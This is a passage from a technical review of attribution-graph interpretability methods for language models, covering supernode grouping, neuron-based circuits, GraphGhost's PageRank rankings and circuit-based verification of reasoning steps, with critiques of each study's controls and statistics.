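One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph would suggest, and the final 8 matches the last digit of 9+9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas 6+6 would give a final 2. The test is stronger evidence for separate paths than for a precise account of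 how the model calculates the last digit.

They also ran three broader tests on the 18-layer model:

- They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than direct edge weights did, and both did better than activation size.
- They compared the influence of one feature on another with the change in the second feature's activation after ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72.
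- They made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that the changes point in the same direction. The agreement became much worse over several layers, especially in the size of the effects.

The first result is direct evidence that summing over paths helps. The second is harder to interpret because the intervention guarantees some of the agreement. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed and hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values within the range of layers where they intervene. They point out that a direct effect between two features is then almost certain to match its edge. A meaningful test has to check whether the effects continue correctly through further features, and the third result suggests that predictions become less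 reliable with distance.

The researchers also had some flexibility in how they intervened in the case studies. They often had to set activations to negative multiples of their original values to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These experiments can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but they don't show that the edge weights predict the size of the effect.

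### What the graphs leave out

Fixed attention weights are the most serious limitation for some prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the first "Sally" to the output, but not that the model selected this word because it had followed "Aunt" earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

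Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

Attribution graphs omit inactive features, although their inactivity may be important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the features for being unable to answer are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this case with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison requires a contrasting prompt, as patching does.

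Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Preparing to say "during", which they would describe as one step, therefore involves different features on different prompts.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues deal with overly specific features by manually grouping similar ones into supernodes. In the graph for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat the three as a unit because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried clustering features automatically but found no method that produced all the groups they needed.

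Grouping features by hand is slow and subjective. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. Their automatic method measures each feature's activity on four or five additional prompts about concepts in the original. If a feature is consistently most active on "Texas", the method puts it in the Texas supernode. If it is active on words such as "is" just before "Austin", the method puts it in a supernode for saying "Austin".

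One test used Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". The method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. This smaller graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public, hand-annotated graph contained only 21 features in five supernodes and had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

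Birardi and Paulo also tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed features for the original city, state and capital, and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Their automatic supernodes changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 states, the hand-made ones for 38, and random features for none. However, only the Dallas features came from the hand-made supernodes, because nobody had annotated the other states' graphs.

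Choosing features by influence alone made the swap work for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though these features had between 1.09 and 2.93 times as much total influence as the automatic supernodes. This is probably because many influential features have the same function for every state, such as detecting that the question asks for a capital. They may be necessary for answering the question without determining which capital the model names.

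The labeled supernodes also did better than random features in three other domains, though not always by as much.

| Task | Labeled supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of supernodes and searched for a strength that worked, so the percentages are best-case results. They ran a similar search for the random features. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did but rarely produced the desired new answer. An experiment that only measures whether the original answer becomes less likely could therefore make an arbitrary group of features look important.

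*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups nodes by their role in the graph. Its nodes are MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B rather than transcoder features. Each neuron gets two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading output logits. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of the similarity between their input lists and the similarity between their output lists, so it is high only if both pairs are similar. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose how many.

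With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, whereas 10.3% of same-group pairs did under k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. But the groups were not very distinct, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A language model then writes a description of each group, and another model predicts the group's numbers from that description. On eight hand-made groups, the first model's descriptions of input tokens scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of output effects scored better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favored the language model, because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts and used another language model as the judge.

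Ablation supported some of the labels. Before ablation, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Ablating a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.

The labels were less reliable in a second experiment. Arora and colleagues used a prompt in which a hurried user asks what to do with five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. The table shows the effects of setting groups of neurons to zero or doubling their activations, along with the correlation between each group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers across variants of the prompt.

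| Label | Correlation | Harmful at zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations would suggest. However, turning off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and turning off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. A label can therefore suggest the opposite of a group's effect, even if it summarizes the attribution data well.

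### Neurons or features as nodes

Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much easier to interpret than neurons. They compared the two using automated interpretability scores and reconstruction error, counting only neurons with activations above a threshold. Both types of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons, and CLTs did best. Still, they expect graphs of raw neurons would produce useful results.

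Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons, because many of them used the entries of an MLP block's output vector as "neurons". The output mixes the hidden units, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual entries to be meaningful. The hidden units are a more natural choice because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

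They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the nodes by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. All other nodes of the same type were set to their average activations. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit is

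$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{all nodes averaged})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all nodes averaged})}.$$

If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with all nodes averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. A second test, called completeness, averages the circuit's nodes and leaves everything else intact. It is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

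Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features when the researchers estimated attributions with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several versions of the activations. This difference disappeared when they used RelP, which, like the local replacement model, treats attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model as constants. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the attribution needed one backward pass instead of ten.

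Neurons have the advantage of needing no additional training, and their graphs have no error nodes because neurons are part of the model. Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons for intermediate steps in the question about Dallas, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

Their main test shows that a small set of neurons is enough for a simple grammatical choice, but not that people can understand those neurons. It also compares neurons with SAE features, not CLT features. The sentences follow fixed templates, which probably makes it easier for one set of neurons to work for all of them. In Li and Subramani's experiments, prompts for the same task had few neurons in common.

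Whether neurons are interpretable may also depend on how broadly researchers want to interpret them. Birardi and Paulo suggest that a neuron with many unrelated meanings could still have a clear role on a small set of related prompts. ADAG relies on a similar idea when it groups neurons by their roles in a particular dataset. CLT features are better for describing a unit's behavior across all kinds of text, but training a CLT is harder to justify for a narrow task where a few hundred neurons are enough.

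## Ranking token and layer pairs with in-degree and PageRank

An attribution graph explains the prediction of a single token, but a language model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers a math problem. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) trace an answer back through all the generated tokens that contributed to it. They merge the resulting graphs, first within each question and then across many questions, and rank the merged graph's nodes by in-degree and PageRank.

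Each node pairs a token with a layer. For example, the_20 stands for the word "the" at layer 20, wherever the word occurs. Dai and colleagues call these pairs neuron nodes, but each pair covers everything at that position in the layer, not one MLP neuron. According to *Graph for LLM (2)* (2025), a tutorial by the paper's first author, a standard graph would also separate the transcoder features, which GraphGhost leaves out for simplicity.

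### Building and merging the graphs

Dai and colleagues train one transcoder for each layer of a model, using answers that the model itself wrote. They then build the graph for a question in four steps:

1. Compute the attribution graph for the final answer token.
2. Find the earlier tokens that contributed to it. If the model generated a contributing token, compute an attribution graph for that token too. If the token comes from the question, stop there.
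3. Repeat until every generated token that contributed has a graph.
4. Merge the graphs, keeping one copy of each node and edge.

The paper illustrates this with 2 + 2 × 4. If the model writes "2 × 4 = 8" and then "2 + 8 = 10", tracing starts at the 10 and leads back to a 2 and the 8. The 8 needs its own graph because the model generated it, and that graph leads back to a 2 and the 4. Both are in the question, so tracing stops.

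To merge the graphs from many questions, Dai and colleagues again keep one copy of every node and edge. They add up each edge's weights over all the questions, then rescale each row of the weight matrix to sum to 1. The main text describes the weights as attribution strengths, but the pseudocode adds 1 whenever an edge appears. The two weightings can give different rankings, because counting adds the same amount for a barely relevant edge as for a decisive one.

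Merging also discards the tokens' positions. In 2 + 2 × 4, the first 2 belongs to the addition and the second to the multiplication, but both become the same node in the merged graph. The merged graph can also contain paths that never occurred. If "7" feeds into the_20 in one question, and the_20 feeds into "lungs" in another, the graph has a path from "7" to "lungs".

Dai and colleagues built graphs for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen and Llama architectures. They used two datasets each for math word problems (GSM8K and MAWPS), logic (ProntoQA and BoolQA), and science (ARC-Easy and QASC). Tracing one question took between half an hour and three hours on an H200 GPU, so a graph of 100 questions would take 50 to 300 hours.

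Two of their choices make the graphs harder to interpret. They kept a larger part of each attribution graph for the Llama models than for the Qwen models, so differences between the two families may come from the pruning. They also chose the transcoders' settings by the reconstruction error in the first layer, but that error doesn't show how accurate the transcoders are in the late layers, where most of the top-ranked nodes are.

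### A five-layer model that finds paths

The idea of merging came from a small model trained on a graph task. Dai and colleagues generated 100,000 directed graphs with ten nodes each and wrote each graph as a list of edges, followed by a start node and an end node. They trained a five-layer transformer to write out the shortest path between those two nodes, and it was right on 98% of the test cases.

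In one example, the path goes from node 4 to node 7 through node 5. When the model is about to write "5", the attribution graph shows the tokens for 4 and 5 combining at layer 3 into a representation of the edge between them. The last position then receives this information, and the model predicts "5". Dai and colleagues call this process token merging.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, the same group (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of traced tokens that belonged to the evidence for the correct answer, such as the edges on the path. The share was 94% in a version of the task with labeled nodes. Of the 264 complete edges that merged, 222 did so at layer 3. Merging tended to happen in later layers for denser graphs.

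The workshop paper also found that these models memorize the larger graph that the training examples are drawn from. With a ten-node graph, a model first learned to give correct paths without seeing any edges, and later learned to use only the edges in the prompt. A model could therefore predict 5 partly because it has memorized that 4 and 5 are connected. Removing the merged representation at layer 3 would help separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports doing this.

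The group also tried to match the graph inside the model directly to the graph in the prompt. In *Graph for LLM (1)* (2025), the first author writes that this failed and concludes that transformers don't reason as people do. That conclusion may be true, but the tracing method could also have caused the failure.

### The highest-ranked nodes

Dai and colleagues interpret a high in-degree in the merged graph as a sign that a node combines information from many sources. To compare layers, they define the in-degree ratio of layer $\ell$ as its share of all incoming edges:

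$$R_\ell=\frac{\sum_i d_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k\sum_i d_i^{(k)}},$$

where $d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the in-degree of node $i$ in layer $\ell$.

This ratio favors late layers because a node can receive edges only from the layers below it. If each of 28 layers had the same number of nodes and every possible edge were equally likely, the top seven layers would receive 44% of the edges. But this can't fully explain the pattern in the real models, where the lowest layers also had a high share. Most tokens merged early, but the period and "the" tended to merge late.

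The tokens with the highest in-degree were mostly spaces, punctuation and common words. In Qwen3-0.6B's graph for ARC, the in-degree of "the" rises from 26 at layer 1 to 289 at layer 20 and 481 at layer 25. Each figure combines the sources of every "the" in every traced question, so it doesn't show that any single occurrence has hundreds of sources.

Dai and colleagues instead use PageRank to find tokens that start a new step of reasoning. They reverse the edges, so the random walk moves from the logits back toward the nodes that contributed to them. For MAWPS, the top 20 nodes in Qwen3-0.6B are spaces, punctuation, line breaks, "0", "the" and "of", all from the last six layers. The top 20 for Llama-8B are all from the last two layers.

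"So" is their main example of a word that starts a reasoning step, but neither it nor any similar connective appears in the published top-20 lists. Some of the top tokens, such as periods and line breaks, could still have this role, because they often end one step and the model has to choose the next step from that position. But they are also common in text that involves no reasoning.

The merged graphs contain some differences between tasks. In a graph of four datasets for Qwen3-0.6B, the token "Adding" appeared for both math datasets, and the answer option "B" at layer 18 appeared only for ARC. The period at layer 22 contributed strongly to the logits in all four.

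### Keeping only the contributing tokens

Dai and colleagues first tested which words in the question mattered. They replaced every question token that didn't contribute to the answer with a blank and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They used 100 questions that all three smaller models could solve. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether the answers matched.

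Keeping the contributing tokens preserved the answer more often than keeping the same number of random tokens. The difference was largest on the math datasets, where the models often gave the same answer with half the question missing. It was smaller on ARC, possibly because a model can sometimes recognize the correct option without the rest of the question.

Random masking is an easy baseline to beat on math problems. If a problem contains three one-digit numbers and half of its tokens are masked at random, all three numbers remain only about one time in eight, so any method that keeps the numbers should do well. Dai and colleagues also used attention, a fairer baseline, but the advantage they discuss for this test is over random masking.

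### Muting nodes

Dai and colleagues next tested the token-layer nodes. They muted a node by setting the values at that layer to zero at every position where the token occurs. This is a much larger intervention than removing a neuron, because each position in Qwen3-0.6B has a vector of 1,024 numbers. If "the" occurs 40 times, muting the_20 sets at least 40,000 values to zero.

The paper describes several striking cases:

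- **Switching to Chinese.** A model was explaining which body systems remove fluid from the lungs. With "the" muted at layer 20, it switched to Chinese partway through its answer.
- **Looping.** With "the" muted at layer 27, a model solving a problem about limes kept repeating "the Sharper Information about".
- **A corrected answer.** A problem asked for the number of crayons after Sam put 4 crayons and 8 scissors on a desk. The model counted the scissors as crayons and answered 19. With the period muted at layer 25, it gave the correct answer, 17.
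- **A different symbol.** With the period muted at layer 17, a model wrote "16 / 8" instead of "16.0 trays ÷ 8.0 trays".

For the first case, Dai and colleagues suggest that muting blocked an English pathway and activated Chinese neurons with the same meaning. They describe the Chinese text as a direct translation of the original answer, but it includes a claim that the lungs need blood to clear excess water, which isn't in the original passage they show.

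The first Chinese characters come immediately after "the", as do the other errors in the passage, which suggests a simpler explanation. Muting probably disrupted next-word prediction at those positions, and the model then continued in Chinese because it had already written some. The loop fits this explanation too. Layer 27 is the last layer of the 28-layer Qwen models (numbered from 0), so no later layer can repair the damage, and the model produces the same wrong continuation after each "the".

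Dai and colleagues conclude from the loop and the corrected answer that "even a single neuron in the middle layer" can change the outcome, but the nodes in those two cases are neither single neurons nor in middle layers. The corrected answer is also one selected example, and a model that answers a question inconsistently may get it right after any disturbance. To show that muting improves reasoning, they would need to count how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it makes correct answers wrong.

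### Comparing ranks 1–10 with ranks 11–20

Dai and colleagues tested the PageRank scores more systematically by muting the top 20 nodes one at a time. They built the graphs from 100 questions but tested the nodes on all 1,772 problems in MAWPS. The table shows the average share of outputs that changed. The last two columns leave out the node with the largest effect in each group of ten.

| Model | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 11–20 | Ranks 1–10, largest omitted | Ranks 11–20, largest omitted |
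|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Nodes ranked 1–10 changed more outputs than those ranked 11–20 in all three models. For Llama, though, the difference comes entirely from one node in each group. Without those two, the averages are almost identical, so PageRank doesn't distinguish between the remaining nodes.

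The node with the largest effect in every model was a space in the last layer. Muting it changed 97% of the outputs in Qwen3-0.6B, 96% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 84% in Llama-8B. These models treat the space before a number as a separate token, so they often predict the first digit from the position of a space. Muting the last layer there will therefore change the answers to math problems. This makes the node important for writing numbers but doesn't show that it has a role in reasoning.

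One entry in the results must be a mistake. The paper lists a space token at layer 31 as the strongest of the nodes ranked 11–20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that model has no layer 31.

Gemini also judged the outputs in this test. For math problems, comparing the final numbers would have been more reliable and would also have shown which answers were correct. The score counts every changed output equally, whether the model made a new mistake, fixed an old one or produced nonsense, so a high score can simply mean that muting broke the model.

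### Frequency and depth as explanations

A token's frequency affects its rank because GraphGhost merges all its occurrences. Suppose that in each of three questions, a noun supplies 60% of the input to the same late node and "the" supplies the other 40%. If each question has a different noun, the merged shares are 20% for each noun and 40% for "the". "The" now ranks first, although it ranked second in every question. Its in-degree also grows, because each new context can add sources.

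The top tokens for different datasets fit this explanation. MAWPS writes whole numbers with a decimal, as in "7.0 crayons", and the top PageRank node for Qwen3-0.6B on this dataset is "0" at layer 27. "0" doesn't appear in the top 20 for any of the logic or science datasets. The period may also rank high on MAWPS partly because it's the decimal point in these numbers. For ProntoQA, which uses invented creatures such as "wumpuses", the tokens with the highest in-degree include "ump" and "uses". Dai and colleagues describe these differences as sensitivity to the domain, but the differences could simply reflect how often each token occurs.

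The muting test, like the ranking, favors frequent tokens. Muting a node can change an answer only if the node's token occurs in the question or the answer. For example, "pages" at layer 31, one of Llama's nodes ranked 11–20, can affect only problems where that word appears. A space or period occurs in almost every problem, usually many times. Frequent tokens therefore tend to have both a high PageRank and a large measured effect, even if each occurrence matters very little.

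Token frequency doesn't fully explain in-degree. The token with the highest in-degree in the distilled Llama model is "contin", which is not a common word. Its rank may come from a few unusual or repetitive answers, since 100 questions is a small sample.

Direct links to the logits probably explain much of the preference for late layers. Every traced token adds a logit where the reversed walk can start. Suppose 400 different logits each give 5% of their weight to the_27, and no edges enter the logits in the reversed graph. With a damping factor of 0.85, the_27 scores $1+0.85\times400\times0.05=18$, compared with 1 for a node with no incoming edges. An early-layer node can also score high, but only if enough of the walk's routes through the layers lead to it.

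Muting late nodes should also have larger effects, because fewer layers remain to compensate for the change. In Qwen3-0.6B, the nodes ranked 1–10 are in layer 25.8 on average, and those ranked 11–20 are in layer 24.1. The averages are 26.6 and 24.9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 30.9 and 30.5 in Llama, which also has the smallest difference in changed outputs. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but depth could account for part of PageRank's apparent success.

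One experiment rules out token frequency as an explanation because it uses the same token throughout. Dai and colleagues muted the period at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B in turn and measured how often the model switched to another language. Switching peaked near the layers with a high in-degree ratio, mostly in the upper part of the model, where more answers also changed. But in-degree and the effect of muting could both be higher there because of depth, so the match doesn't show that nodes matter because they merge information.

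### Missing controls and the authors' cautions

Comparing ranks 1–10 with ranks 11–20 omits the most basic control, muting random nodes. If muting random nodes from the last few layers changed as many answers, the PageRank scores would add nothing. A stricter control would mute nodes with the same layer and token frequency but a low PageRank. Another test could rank nodes by token count within the last few layers and check whether PageRank does better. Li and Subramani apply the same principle by using random sets of components matched for size and type.

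Another useful test would be to mute a node on unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani ablated circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. With one of their attribution methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In GraphGhost, the_27 is the top node for GSM8K, BoolQA, QASC and ARC, so muting it might disrupt almost any text the model writes.

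Dai and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can be noisy or incomplete, which can add false edges or omit real ones. The workshop paper cautions that small models trained from scratch differ from real language models. The tutorial notes that the code uses only a simple type of transcoder and still lacks a script for evaluating it.

Dai and colleagues also softened their main claims in the abstract of the second version, which they posted in January 2026. They now describe the graph's properties as "closely associated with" influential tokens and nodes, and report "measurable changes" when they perturb important nodes. The experiments support this wording better than they support statements in the body of the same version, such as the claim that internal graph structures "fundamentally shape" how tokens influence reasoning.

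### Other ways to merge prompts

Graphs can be merged without combining every occurrence of a token. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that adding up scores over positions can favor an edge with many small effects over one with a single large effect. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out.

They measured both problems in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming Mary as the person John gave a drink to. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top edges, compared with 3.9% between subsets.

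Haklay and colleagues therefore keep positions separate. For prompts with different wording or length, they merge tokens by their role in the sentence. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt are both labeled as the subject, although "Black Plague" is longer and shares no tokens with "war".

Haklay and colleagues kept positions separate, which let them reach similar faithfulness on the year-completion task with orders of magnitude fewer edges. In GraphGhost, role labels could separate the decimal point in "7.0" from the period at the end of a sentence. They would be harder to assign to free-form reasoning, which varies much more than these prompts.

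*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, merges features over several phrasings of the same fact. Within each prompt, it adds up a feature's scores at all positions and divides the total by that prompt's median, so that a prompt with unusually large scores doesn't dominate the result. The method also discards features whose direction of change is inconsistent between prompts.

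The method then combines the scores with a power mean,

$$\left(\frac1m\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ in prompt $p$ and $m$ is the number of prompts. A $\rho$ of ½ rewards features that recur in many prompts, and a $\rho$ of 2 rewards features with a high score in any one of them. Suppose feature A scores 1 in each of four prompts, while feature B scores 4 in one and 0 in the others. With $\rho=½$, A gets 1 and B gets 0.25. With $\rho=2$, A still gets 1, but B gets 2. A plain sum gives both features 4, so it can't distinguish a feature that always contributes a little from one that is decisive once.

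## Using graph statistics to detect reasoning errors

GraphGhost ranks a graph's nodes by in-degree and PageRank. Similar statistics, such as the number of edges or the highest PageRank, can describe a whole graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether whole-graph statistics can reveal a language model's reasoning mistakes. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), computes an attribution graph for each step of a model's written solution and trains a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones.

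### From a reasoning step to a list of numbers

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators, and word problems from GSM8K. They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers and traced the graph from the last token of each step. They then pruned the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and calculated three families of statistics:

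- Global statistics include the number of active features before and after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens.
- Node statistics include the average influence of the nodes, the average and maximum activation of the features, and the number of active features in each layer.
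- Topological statistics include density, degree, betweenness, the number of disconnected parts and the length of the shortest paths.

Density is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes:

$$\rho=\frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}.$$

The six-node example from the first section has a density of 0.2, which is its six edges divided by its 30 ordered pairs of nodes. An attribution graph has no cycles, so two nodes can have an edge in only one direction and the density can't exceed 0.5.

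The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It needs labeled examples. For the Boolean and arithmetic steps, the researchers kept a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be a valid calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier one.

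### Accuracy when errors are rare

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect ranking scores 100. The last two columns of the table show CRV's precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and its false alarms.

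| Dataset | Incorrect steps | Best baseline, AUROC | CRV, AUROC | Precision averaged over thresholds | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 0.97% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 28.92% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 14.3% | 80% |

CRV ranks the steps better than all ten baselines on every dataset, but on the Boolean task its precision is below 1%. Only about 50 of the test set's roughly 25,000 steps are wrong. When the classifier catches 95% of those errors, it also flags 79% of the correct steps, producing about 20,000 false alarms for 48 errors caught. Even a classifier that flagged only 1% of the correct steps would produce about 250 false alarms, five for every error it caught. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

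The baselines were also weaker than they could have been. Eight of the ten are scores that need no training, such as the model's confidence in its next token. The other two are probes, small classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states. The probes scored only 53 to 56. On the Boolean and GSM8K datasets, they worked best with the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before any attention or MLP block. The low scores could mean that the hidden states contain little information about errors or that these probes were poor at finding it.

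Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CRV takes too much computation to use as an everyday checker. They present it as a tool for studying how models make mistakes, so it matters which statistics the classifier relies on.

### How much the graph's shape adds

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on the arithmetic data.

| Statistics used | AUROC | Average precision | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
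|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 28.92% | 37% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 24.35% | 45% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 23.25% | 49% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 26.83% | 39% |

Removing topology lowers AUROC the least, by 1.6 points, and leaves it 14 points above the best baseline. Topology alone may still be informative, because the feature families overlap. Density, for example, depends on the number of nodes, which is a global statistic. The paper doesn't include a classifier trained on topology alone, which would show how informative it is.

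The density of the graphs may explain part of this result. In a conference poster, Zhao and colleagues report densities of roughly 0.20 to 0.32 on GSM8K, even after pruning. Since the maximum is 0.5, around half of all possible edges are present. In such a dense graph, most nodes are one or two edges apart, and few can be bottlenecks. The weighted betweenness scores are also hard to interpret. Finding shortest paths requires edge lengths, but the edge weights are signed attributions, and their average on GSM8K is negative. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they convert these weights into lengths.

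In the poster, correct and incorrect GSM8K steps also differ most in their total number of active features, with means 0.855 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.600 for density. But this total is probably little more than a count of tokens. The transcoders allow at most 128 active features per token in each of the 32 layers, or 4,096 per token, so the plotted range of 0.5 to 2 million features corresponds to about 120 to 490 tokens.

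If both groups of steps have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a difference of 0.855 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 73, slightly higher than the full classifier's 70.17. The length of the text so far might therefore predict errors on GSM8K about as well as CRV does. One reason could be that the labeling rules count introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct, and these phrases usually come early in the text.

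Length is less likely to explain the whole result for arithmetic, because CRV also outperformed the baselines when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. A classifier trained on all lengths together could use length as a clue, since the model's final answers were correct 95% of the time with three operators but only 53% of the time with ten. Even when the number of operators is fixed, steps differ in position and difficulty, which could also serve as clues.

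Other recent work deals with such problems more directly:

- *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which looks for false statements using attention graphs, summarizes each head's scores by percentiles because features for individual edges would depend on the length of the sentence.
- *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares the step where a solution fails with other steps at a similar relative position. A probe's predicted correctness was still lower at the failed step in an 8-billion-parameter model.
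- *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses curvature, a statistic of how the two ends of an edge connect to their surroundings. As a control, it gives the same verifiers simpler attention statistics to see whether these bring the same improvement.

Transcoder features may also help without a graph. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses a classifier that reads the feature activations directly to distinguish two types of failed solution. At a model size of 8 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was 5.5 points higher than the best baseline without hidden states, and it also outperformed the same classifier on hidden states. The paper suggests this is partly because the classifier has 40 to 64 times as many inputs, but it does not test a random set of inputs of the same size.

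### Transfer between tasks

Zhao and colleagues next trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others. The table shows AUROC.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

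Only one of the six transfers beats the best baseline, and only by 2.8 points. Two score below 50, so those classifiers tend to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones. Training on all three datasets works much better on arithmetic and GSM8K, but it lowers the Boolean score by more than ten points.

Zhao and colleagues plausibly conclude that each kind of reasoning fails in its own way. But the classifiers could also have learned the typical features of error-prone steps in one dataset, including how much text comes before them. A rule such as "flag steps above 300 tokens" would also fail to transfer from short expressions to word problems. Matching correct and incorrect steps by length and position before training would help separate these explanations.

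### Predicting an error and causing it

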